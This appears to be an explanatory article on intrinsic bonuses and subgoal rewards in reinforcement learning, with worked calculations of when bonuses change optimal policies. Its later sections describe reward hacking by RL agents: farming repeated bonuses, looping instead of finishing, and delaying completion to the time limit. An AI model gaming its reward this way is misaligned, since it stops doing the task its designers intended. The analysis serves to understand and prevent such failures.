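# Intrinsic bonuses for optional subgoals and how they change the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents

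## Rewards, bonuses and optional subgoals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action. Designers choose it to match the task, for instance 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for everything else. In many tasks that reward comes too rarely for the program to learn from it, so designers add further rewards for actions such as entering an unfamiliar room, picking up a key or calling a software tool. These additions often speed up learning, but they also change what the program is learning to do, and some programs collect the extra reward without finishing the task.

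### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. A small maze from Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1991) illustrates the other basic terms. The maze is a 6-by-9 grid with some barriers, a start and a goal. The state is the square the agent occupies. The actions are moves up, down, left and right, and a move into a barrier leaves the agent where it was. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The agent starts without any of this information.

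A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers compare policies by their return, the sum of the rewards each policy earns over time, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1. The reward for the next move counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.95, the shortest route through Sutton's maze, which takes 14 moves, has a return of 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. A 20-move route to the same reward has a return of about 0.38.

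The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Under a good policy, a state one move from the goal has a value of 1, and a state two moves away has a value of 0.95. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition of an optimal policy as one whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Several policies may be optimal, since two different 14-move routes through the maze would be equally good.

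### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

Until the agent in the maze reaches the goal by chance, every return it has seen is zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. Learning is slow even after the first success. Sutton found that for an agent learning purely by trial and error, each trip added only one step to the policy, so halfway through its second trip the agent had learned only the last move before the goal.

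Random wandering reaches the goal of a 54-square maze sooner or later, but it works much less well on tasks that need several events in the right order. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. The agent therefore has to turn on the light (it cannot tell the blocks apart in the dark), start the music, turn the light off again and kick the ball into the bell, which takes 14 steps in all. If each step offered four choices and all 14 had to be right, a random agent would succeed about once in 268 million attempts. The odds in the playroom are better because the agent can undo mistakes, but an agent rewarded only for the monkey's cry still found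 the task hard. A second agent, which also earned bonuses for changes in light and sound, learned it much more easily.

Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, but Yuan notes that the guarantee assumes the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that never leaves the first room is far from meeting that condition.

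The difficulty persists with newer algorithms. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in much of this research, on a small grid task called DoorKey. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In a sample of 200 layouts, the shortest solutions took 9 to 26 steps. With only the task reward, and with a common training setting switched on, PPO solved the task in 11 of 20 runs.

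### The combined reward

The usual remedy is to train the agent on a sum:

r = r_ext + β r_int

Here r_ext is the task reward, given for what the designer wants done, and r_int is the bonus. The bonus coefficient β, also written as η, λ or "coef" in papers, sets how much a unit of bonus counts relative to a unit of task reward.

Suppose that a bell stands in a side passage of Sutton's maze, two moves off the 14-move route, at a point five moves from the start. Entering the bell's square earns a bonus of 1, once, and the trial ends at the goal. Going by way of the bell takes 18 moves and lowers the task return from 0.51 to 0.42. The bonus arrives on the seventh move, so it adds about 0.74 β, and the detour is worthwhile when β exceeds about 0.13. Below that value, the optimal policy skips the bell, though an agent that has not yet found the goal may still learn to visit the bell first.

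A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the bonus it multiplies. Metoyer used 1 for one kind of bonus and 0.001 for another. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) allow β to shrink during training. They also point out that maximising the sum can be interpreted as maximising the task return while requiring a minimum amount of exploration.

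In some experiments the exact value of the coefficient hardly matters. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that halving or doubling the coefficient changed how fast a language-model agent learned a simulated paint-mixing task, but the agent finished at about the same level. Without the bonus, performance levelled off lower. This result comes from only one task, though, and in the bell example a change from 0.1 to 0.2 alters the optimal route.

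The subscripts stand for "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", words that come from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the two can't be cleanly separated in a learning machine. Curiosity, for example, depends both on an object in the world and on what the agent already knows about it, and the learning algorithm handles a reward in the same way wherever it comes from. Usage therefore varies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes a language model's reward for putting its answer inside the correct tags as intrinsic, and its reward for a correct answer as extrinsic. A narrower usage keeps "intrinsic" for bonuses that depend on the agent's own experience, such as novelty, so a fixed reward for correct tags is a bonus but not an intrinsic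 one. Task rewards are easier to distinguish from bonuses because, as the 2025 paper observes, only the reward for correctness is necessary for learning an optimal policy.

### Optional subgoals and required steps

An optional subgoal is a state or event, such as the bell in the maze, that may earn the agent a bonus but isn't needed to complete the task. The key in DoorKey is not optional, because the agent needs it to unlock the door that leads to the goal.

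Whether a subgoal is optional depends on the task. Singh and colleagues chose to reward changes in light and sound because these events are unrelated to any particular task. Turning on the light is required if the agent must make the monkey cry out, but would be optional if it only had to kick the ball. A required event can also become optional within a single attempt. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up the key once, but dropping it and picking it up again brings the agent no closer to the goal. A bonus for "picking up a key" may reward both pickups.

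Rewarding required steps can also be unsafe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a toy environment in which the agent can reach a very valuable state only by passing through one that carries a small penalty. After reaching the valuable state, the agent must wait a long time before it can try again. If the designer's reward function gives even a modest positive reward for the intermediate state, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. Every successful route includes that state, so the problem is how often the agent can collect the reward. Optional subgoals add another problem, because even a single visit may be a detour.

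### What bonuses reward, and how often

Most bonuses reward one of three things. Some reward novelty (states the agent has seldom visited) or surprise (outcomes it failed to predict). Others reward events that a designer has specified in advance, such as grasping a key or opening a door. A third group rewards control over the environment, using measures such as empowerment, which is how much the agent's actions influence what happens next.

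The boundaries between these types of bonus are loose. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts 24 bonuses into curiosity, entropy and competency, which correspond roughly to surprise, novelty and control. This scheme covers drives that work without a designer's knowledge of the task, and has no separate category for named events. The playroom agent mixes the types because its designers picked the events, but the size of each bonus depended on how poorly the agent had predicted the event, so the bonus shrank as the agent learned.

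How often an agent receives a bonus can matter more than which event earns it. Metoyer's experiments include some event bonuses that the agent receives every time the event occurs and others that it receives once per episode (one attempt at the task). A much stricter rule gives the bonus only once in all of training. Many novelty bonuses fall between giving the full bonus every time and giving it only once, because they shrink with each repeat.

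Suppose the bell in the maze now gives the bonus β on every visit. The agent can step off the bell's square and back on, collecting β every second move. For β above about 0.07, the optimal policy is to do this forever and never go to the goal. The one-time bonus made a detour worthwhile only at roughly twice that value, and the agent still finished the maze after the detour. Repeating an event for its bonus is called farming.

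### Origins

Artificial curiosity for learning agents took its modern form around 1990. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". The agent's reward was any external reward plus the change in the reliability of its predictions. This is the combined reward with β set to 1. In a simulated world of 100 states that behaved partly at random, the curious agent's prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. An earlier version, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded prediction error itself.

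Sutton's maze paper introduced its "exploration bonus" for the more practical reason that the world might change. The bonus grew with the time since the agent had last tried an action in a given state. (Dayan and Sejnowski's 1996 paper, *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, traced the idea to a 1990 paper by Sutton.) In one experiment, three agents spent 3,000 steps in a maze with only a long route to the goal, and then Sutton opened a shortcut. Only the agent with the bonus found it. Before the change, that agent had earned reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept retrying actions it had neglected. Sutton concluded that in a world that never changed, it would eventually do worse than the same agent without the bonus.

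Bonuses for named events entered the field largely through robotics. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had used the term "shaping" for training animals by rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour he wanted. In the 1990s Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti applied the term to training robots, and Maja Matarić rewarded foraging robots for intermediate events such as grasping a puck. Work on potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, followed at the end of that decade. Research on shaping has since merged with research on exploration bonuses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats exploration bonuses as a kind of shaping in which the reward changes as the agent gains experience.

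### Does the best agent on the combined reward do the task?

Sutton's remark about the unchanging world implies one of the two problems with bonuses. An agent trained on the combined reward learns to maximise the combined return, and the policy that does so may not be the one that does best on the task. The second problem arises in training, because even if the same policy is best for both, the learning algorithm still has to find it.

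The policies sometimes coincide whatever the coefficient. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a task in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence of symbols. Each further correct symbol improves the task return and can never reduce the total bonus, so an agent gains nothing by trading one for the other. When the task reward is sparse, the proof also needs γ to be close enough to 1. The result covers any non-negative bonus that depends only on what the agent has observed so far. As the paper says, the result is about the objective, and it does not establish how training will go.

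The bonus and the goal rarely align this well. In the maze with the bell, they lie in different directions, and the bonus coefficient determines which way the optimal policy goes. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best solution, and they favour bonuses that fade to zero once the agent has learned its surroundings.

An agent can still fail at a task when solving it would earn more total reward than failing, as Metoyer's main experiment shows. The agent earned a bonus for relieving three simulated needs, and it had one extra action that reset all of them at once. Metoyer calculated that an agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, however it used that action, and found a way of solving the task that earned more on every one of the 200 layouts checked. PPO agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action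 and in 71 of 80 without it, on the same random seeds.

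## How curiosity and subgoal bonuses are computed and why they help

A bonus rule converts part of the agent's experience, such as a visit count or a prediction error, into reward. Some bonuses never shrink, while others shrink as the agent learns, which limits how much reward it can collect from any one place.

### Visit counts

The simplest rule keeps a tally N of how often the agent has visited a state, or tried a particular action there, and pays

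bonus = β / √N

The square root comes from statistics. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), uncertainty about an action's results shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least. Some researchers have used β/N, which falls faster. With β = 1, the two rules pay these amounts:

| Visit | β/√N | β/N |
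|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3rd | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100th | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Over the first 100 visits, the square-root bonus, which declines more slowly, totals 18.6 and the other totals 5.2. An algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008 uses the square-root bonus and guarantees a limit on how far the agent can fall short of optimal behaviour while it learns. In 2009, Kolter and Ng showed that no algorithm whose bonus stays below β/N can offer this kind of guarantee, because it may stop exploring too soon.

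Plain counts stop working when the agent's input is a video image. Two frames are rarely identical, so almost every frame has a count of zero when it appears, and the bonus can't distinguish a new room from a familiar one in which an enemy has moved. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates how probable each frame is, given everything the agent has seen. If ρ is the frame's probability before the latest sighting and ρ′ is its probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

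N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A frame whose probability jumps after one sighting must be fairly new to the model. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is a tenth as large. In *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different positions each time.

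Most published agents had scored near zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues used a pseudo-count bonus with β = 0.05 to train an agent that regularly passed through 15 of those rooms, a large advance at the time.

### Prediction error

Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent when its prediction of what will happen next is wrong. The best-known version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Its inputs are the current frame, the agent's action and the next frame.

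A neural network first compresses each frame into a code φ, a list of 288 numbers. A forward model then predicts the next code from the current code and the action. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted code φ̂ and the actual one:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The module predicts codes because pixels contain too much irrelevant detail. An agent that had to predict every pixel of a tree in the wind would keep making errors, and earning bonuses, for as long as it watched the leaves. To keep such details out of the code, Pathak and colleagues trained the compressing network together with an inverse model, which infers the agent's action from two successive codes. The movement of the leaves doesn't help the model infer the action, so training doesn't push the network to encode it.

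They tested the module in a maze of nine rooms from the video game *Doom*, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard algorithm of the time always found it with the bonus and never without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus succeeded in 66% of runs (with only three runs per method), while a version that predicted raw pixels never did. The researchers also replaced the bonus with random numbers. None of those agents reached the vest, so the benefit didn't come from just adding variation to the reward.

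The bonus fades wherever the agent can learn to predict the results of its actions. It does not fade for random outcomes that reach the code, such as static on a television. Fading can also make the agent's policy worse if the agent has no other reward. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward, then moved it to the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319. After further curiosity-only training there, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict much of what came before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. The researchers compared this to boredom.

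### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the forecast of the next frame with an artificial prediction task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The numbers have no meaning, but the same observation always produces the same list. Training adjusts the other network, the predictor, to reproduce these lists for the observations that the agent has encountered. The bonus is the error that remains:

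bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests that the observation is new. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits, training a predictor mostly on zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

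Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points give similar outputs for familiar inputs and different ones for unfamiliar inputs, so the variance of their outputs is a common measure of uncertainty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that the expected RND error equals this variance for idealised networks of infinite width.

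The RND bonus fades at a rate that cannot be calculated in advance. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate depends on how the predictor learns, whereas a count bonus follows a known formula. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fact that the signal eventually disappears as one of the method's main drawbacks, since the predictor may become accurate even on states the agent has rarely visited. The size of the prediction error also varies between games and over time, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary.

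Burda and colleagues also changed how the agent adds up its bonuses. In most games the return stops at "game over", so a risky jump towards an unexplored room could make the agent lose all its future bonuses. They let the bonus return continue into the next game. They still ended the task return at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. The agent estimates the two returns separately and adds the estimates together.

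The best agent in a 2018 study often found 22 of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* and occasionally completed the level. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game score, still consistently found more than half of the rooms. They had to pick up keys and open doors to reach new rooms, so they earned points as a side effect. Once these interactions became repetitive, the agents had no reason to continue them, so their scores were not consistently high.

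### Information gain

Prediction error measures how wrong the agent was. Information gain measures how much it learned. *VIME* (2016), short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, applies the idea to neural networks. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) writes the reward as

r + η D_KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

where r is the task reward and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an observation has moved the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

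Suppose an agent finds a lever and thinks it equally likely that the lever always opens the gate or never does. The agent pulls it and the gate opens. The probability that the lever always works rises from 0.5 to 1, so the agent gains one bit of information about the lever. A second pull gives the result the agent now expects, so it gains nothing. Tossing a coin the agent already knows is fair also tells it nothing new about the coin, even though each toss is unpredictable.

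Beliefs about a complicated world are much harder to represent. VIME uses a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. Exact updates are not feasible, so VIME approximates them, and the quality of the approximation affects exploration. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* compared two ways of training the network on three tasks, and the one that represented uncertainty better led to more efficient exploration on all three.

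Information gain shrinks quickly as observations accumulate. Bellemare and colleagues proved that when the beliefs are about how often states occur, the gain from an observation is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count from the same model. The gain therefore falls at least as fast as the right-hand column of the table above, which is too fast for the strongest guarantees, according to Kolter and Ng's result. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approximation, in which the total information from N trials of an action is log(1 + N). The first trial adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29.

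### Empowerment

Empowerment depends on what the agent can bring about, whether or not it has done so before. Its formal definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is the mutual information between the agent's action A and the next state S′, or how many bits of information the action gives about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the mutual information as the variety of next states minus the unpredictability that remains once the action is known.

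In a world without randomness, the unpredictability is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach. In Sutton's maze, a square with four open sides has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corridor, the agent can go forward, go back, or bump into a wall and stay where it is, so it has three possible next states and an empowerment of 1.58 bits. A dead end has an empowerment of 1 bit. If the floor were so slippery that all four moves gave the same probability distribution over next states, the empowerment would be zero.

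These figures cover only one move. Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment over a sequence of n actions and the state in which it ends, according to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). With four actions, there are 256 sequences of length four. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that the exact quantity takes so much computation that researchers usually approximate it. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) calculated one-step empowerment with a standard iterative algorithm for an agent on a small grid. For an agent that learned from images, they dropped the maximum and assumed random actions.

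Empowerment does not decrease as the agent revisits a state. A square with four exits has an empowerment of 2 bits on the first visit and on the thousandth, though the agent's estimate may change while it is still learning what its actions do.

### Comparing the bonuses

In the most extensive recent comparison, Keller and colleagues tested 24 bonuses on agents that all learned a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. The agents first explored with only the bonus as reward. The researchers then kept the world model, discarded what the agents had learned about the task, and trained them on the task reward. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of task training. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps, and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

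The curious agent saves experience only during task training. Its exploration phase took 5 million steps, so it used more experience overall. The approach makes most sense when task rewards are hard to provide or when several tasks can share one world model.

The best bonus in Craftax was Never Give Up, which multiplies the RND error by a measure of novelty within the current episode. As a group, prediction and uncertainty bonuses did best, and bonuses related to empowerment did poorly when agents learned from images. No bonus was best in every setting, and more complex bonuses often did no better than simpler ones. Over nine settings, plain prediction error in the world model's latent code improved results by an average of 18%, compared with 13% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

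Rewards based on knowledge of the task can work even better. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents for a million steps in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based. Agents with a reward tailored to the game's achievements outperformed those with general-purpose bonuses on most measures of exploration.

### Bonuses for named events: the playroom

Singh and colleagues call the changes in light and sound that earn bonuses in their playroom "salient events". When one occurs for the first time, for example when the light comes on, the agent creates an option for it. An option is a reusable way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, and this one stops when the light comes on. The agent also begins to learn a model of the option, which estimates how likely the option is to bring about the event from each state. Every time the event occurs, the agent receives

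bonus = c (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the event just beforehand and c is a constant. If P was 0.1, the bonus is 0.9c. Once the model is accurate and P has reached 0.95, the bonus is 0.05c.

After each action, the agent updates all the options that the action is relevant to, so an attempt to ring the bell may also improve its skill at turning on the light. It then updates its estimate of the action's value, using the sum of the task reward and the bonus. Because the bonus is used only in this second update, it affects which events the agent pursues, while each option learns separately how to reach its own event.

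These updates produce a cycle. A few surprising flashes of light make the light switch attractive, so the agent returns to it repeatedly. As its skill and model improve, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on to something else. In the experiment, the agent learned to control the light first and more complicated events later. It kept using the switch after the bonus faded, because the harder events depended on it. It learned to cause the hardest event, the monkey's cry, after relatively few bonuses, because it could use skills it already had.

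The agent's advantage on the monkey task, averaged over 100 repetitions, came from the bonus and the skills together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The salient events also included every major step of that task, so a playroom full of lights and sounds unrelated to the monkey would have been a harder test.

### Why a different reward can serve the task better

Training an agent on something other than the task reward may produce a better result, even if the task reward already describes what the designer wants. To explain why, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish fitness, which scores how well the agent has done over its whole life, from the reward function, which the agent learns from. They define the optimal reward function for a given agent and range of environments as the one that leads to the highest average fitness.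 An agent with limited time and a simple learning algorithm may achieve higher fitness if its reward function also rewards things other than fitness.

In one experiment, an agent lives for 20,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escapes. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness. The boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent cannot gain fitness during that time.

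The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave positive rewards for having just eaten. It gave a penalty of 0.05 for most steps on which the agent was hungry, but only 0.01 if a box was half-open, as it is just after the agent opens it. Opening a box was thus slightly better than doing nothing, even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives and began eating at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to start learning then.

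Barto relates the result to evolution. Animals may enjoy play and exploration because these activities helped their ancestors survive, even though the benefit was indirect and came much later.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the benefit comes from the agent's limitations. Their agent searched for worms in three dead-end corridors, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. It could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead, and in some positions it had to plan eight moves ahead to foresee reaching the next worm. The researchers added a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently in its current position. The bonus helped agents that could plan a few moves ahead, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning would have. It made no difference to agents that could not plan at all or could plan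 eight or more moves ahead.

The effect was larger when the agent could see a worm only from the worm's own square. Under this condition, an agent trained on the task reward alone ate less than one that moved at random. With the best mixture of task reward and bonus, the agent ate about 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for random movement and 0.115 for an agent that remembered where it had looked. That mixture gave the bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward other than the task reward.

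The argument shows that a better reward than the task reward can exist, but not which one. Both teams found theirs by testing many candidates on simulated agents and keeping those that did best on the real objective, a check that a designer skips when choosing a bonus and coefficient by intuition.

### How much to pay for a subgoal

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, examined the size of subgoal rewards in a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and must reach the goal at the right end. It learns using Q-learning with a discount factor γ of 0.95.

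The first experiments compared rewards without subgoals. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere led to slow learning, as in Sutton's maze. A penalty of 1 for every step worked much better. The agent's value estimates all start at zero and soon become negative for the actions it tries, so it prefers untried actions. The step penalty therefore acts much like a novelty bonus. Combining the penalty with a reward of 1 at the goal also worked well.

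Sowerby and colleagues then made every third state a subgoal, 19 in all, and reduced the penalty there from 1 to 0.7. The agent learned more slowly than it did with the step penalty and goal reward alone, even though the subgoals lie directly on the route.

A calculation suggests why. An agent that walks to the goal passes one subgoal in every three steps and receives an average penalty of 0.9 per step, compared with 0.85 for an agent that keeps stepping on and off the same subgoal. Walking to the goal is still the better policy because the penalties stop there, but the goal is so far away that discounting makes this advantage small. From the first subgoal, the return is about −16.88 for walking to the goal and −16.92 for stepping back and forth forever. Q-learning has to detect this difference of 0.04 from noisy early estimates.

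Sowerby and colleagues used linear programming, an optimisation method, to find better subgoal rewards. The rewards increased with each subgoal as the agent approached the goal. Agents learned considerably faster with them than with equal rewards for every subgoal, and faster than with no subgoal rewards. However, calculating them requires the correct action in every state, which a designer facing a new task usually doesn't know.

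With equal bonuses, the margin for error is very small. If the penalty at each subgoal were 0.68 instead of 0.7, stepping back and forth would have the higher return, and the optimal policy from the start of the chain would never reach the goal.

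## When a bonus makes the wrong behaviour optimal

Many tasks have tipping points like the one in Sowerby and colleagues' chain of states, and a designer can calculate them in a simple task. They depend on how far the agent must detour to reach the subgoal, how often it receives the bonus, and whether reaching the goal ends the episode.

### A detour for a single payment

Suppose that a goal at the end of a corridor pays 1 and is 10 steps away. An optional subgoal lies off the direct route. The agent can reach it at step 5, but the whole trip then takes 16 steps. The discount γ is 0.99, and a reward at step t adds γᵗ times its size to the return. (The maze examples used one factor of γ fewer. That scales every return equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.)

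The direct route has a return of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. On the longer trip the goal contributes 0.99¹⁶, or 0.851, and the subgoal contributes 0.99⁵b, or 0.951b, where b is the bonus after multiplication by its coefficient. If the subgoal pays only once, the detour is optimal when

γ⁵b + γ¹⁶ > γ¹⁰, which means b > γ⁵ − γ¹¹ ≈ 0.056

The threshold equals the return the agent loses by reaching the goal later. From step 5, the goal is 5 steps away on the direct route and 11 steps away through the subgoal.

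A one-time bonus does limited damage. Once the agent has collected it, the goal is the only reward left, so the optimal policy is to go there next. The task return falls by about 6%, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 10. The loss is larger if the corridor has many side passages, each with its own bonus.

Sutton's exploring agent lost a little reward to detours of this kind before the shortcut opened. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, includes a task called FourRooms in which the agent only has to reach a goal. PPO agents with no bonus succeeded in 27% of their final training episodes. With hand-written bonuses, model-written bonuses or random network distillation, they succeeded in 6% to 23%. Detours may explain part of the drop, but the experiment did not measure them.

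### Payment on every visit

Now suppose the subgoal pays b on every visit, and the agent can step off it and back on in two steps. It collects b at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on. If it never leaves, its return is

b(γ⁵ + γ⁷ + γ⁹ + …) = bγ⁵ / (1 − γ²) ≈ 47.8b

This exceeds the direct route's 0.904 when b is above about 0.019. The threshold is roughly a third of that for a single bonus, because each new bonus has to offset a delay of two steps instead of six.

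A bonus of 0.03 therefore changes the optimal behaviour under only one of the two rules. If the agent receives the bonus once, the detour returns 0.880, which is still less than the direct route. If it receives the bonus on every visit, looping forever returns 1.43 and the agent never earns the task reward. The loop takes 50 visits to overtake the direct route, but nothing limits the number of visits.

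Collecting the bonus a few times and then finishing is never optimal. After each visit the agent faces the same choice, so if one more round is worthwhile, so is the next. An agent already at the subgoal has slightly more reason to stay than an agent at the start has to go there, because the goal is now 11 steps away. The threshold for that agent is 0.018.

The threshold falls as the goal gets further away. If the goal is 100 steps from the start and the subgoal is still at step 5, a bonus of 0.008 per visit is enough to make looping optimal. This is awkward for designers because an agent most needs a bonus when the goal is distant.

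### Payments that stop at the goal

Looping is attractive partly because reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no further reward. Suppose instead that the episode continues and the agent returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. The direct route then gives a reward of 1 at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, for a return of 9.46. Looping at the subgoal is better only if b exceeds about 0.20, ten times the earlier threshold.

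A bonus can discourage finishing even when there is no subgoal to visit. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post on intrinsic rewards, gives the example of an "aliveness" bonus, a, which the agent receives on every step until the episode ends. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive 1, or stay and receive a now and on every later step, which is worth a/(1 − γ), or 100a when γ = 0.99. If a is above 0.01, the optimal policy is never to finish, however close the goal is. If the agent started again after each success, it would receive the bonus whatever it did, so the bonus would not change the optimal policy. Burda and colleagues removed a similar incentive by letting the bonus return continue past "game over".

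Most experiments limit the length of an episode, which changes the best policy again. With the repeated bonus of 0.03 and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that loops until time runs out has a return of 0.887, slightly less than the direct route. The best policy is to collect the bonus 43 times and reach the goal on step 100, for a return of 1.20. An agent that can tell how much time is left would therefore finish every episode at the last moment. Its success rate would be perfect, so only the length of its episodes would reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that bonuses on every step can favour longer episodes and delayed endings in this way.

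The table gives the three thresholds for the original corridor, with no time limit, and shows what happens if γ falls to 0.9.

| When the agent receives the bonus | Threshold | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the subgoal | γ⁵ − γ¹¹ | 0.056 | 0.277 |
| On every visit to the subgoal | γ⁵ − γ⁷ | 0.019 | 0.112 |
| On every step before the goal | 1 − γ | 0.010 | 0.100 |

All three thresholds rise with the lower discount factor, because delay reduces a reward's value more and a long series of bonuses is worth less. Lowering γ does not reliably help, though. If the goal is 100 steps away, the threshold for repeated visits falls from 0.008 at γ = 0.99 to less than 0.00001 at γ = 0.9, because the goal's discounted value at the start is then almost zero. As γ approaches 1, all three thresholds approach zero.

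The thresholds are proportional to the goal reward, so a goal worth 10 would raise them tenfold. *Goal Hijacking* points out that the discounted total of a bonus has an upper limit, and that a designer could in principle set the goal reward above it. Lowering the bonus coefficient has the same effect on the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice of reducing the coefficient until the unwanted behaviour disappears. This may also make the bonus less helpful, and in general it does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. In the corridor, a designer can calculate a safe value from the distances, but in a new task they are usually unknown.

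### The bicycle

The best-known early example of repeated collection comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres, according to Randløv and Alstrøm's account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

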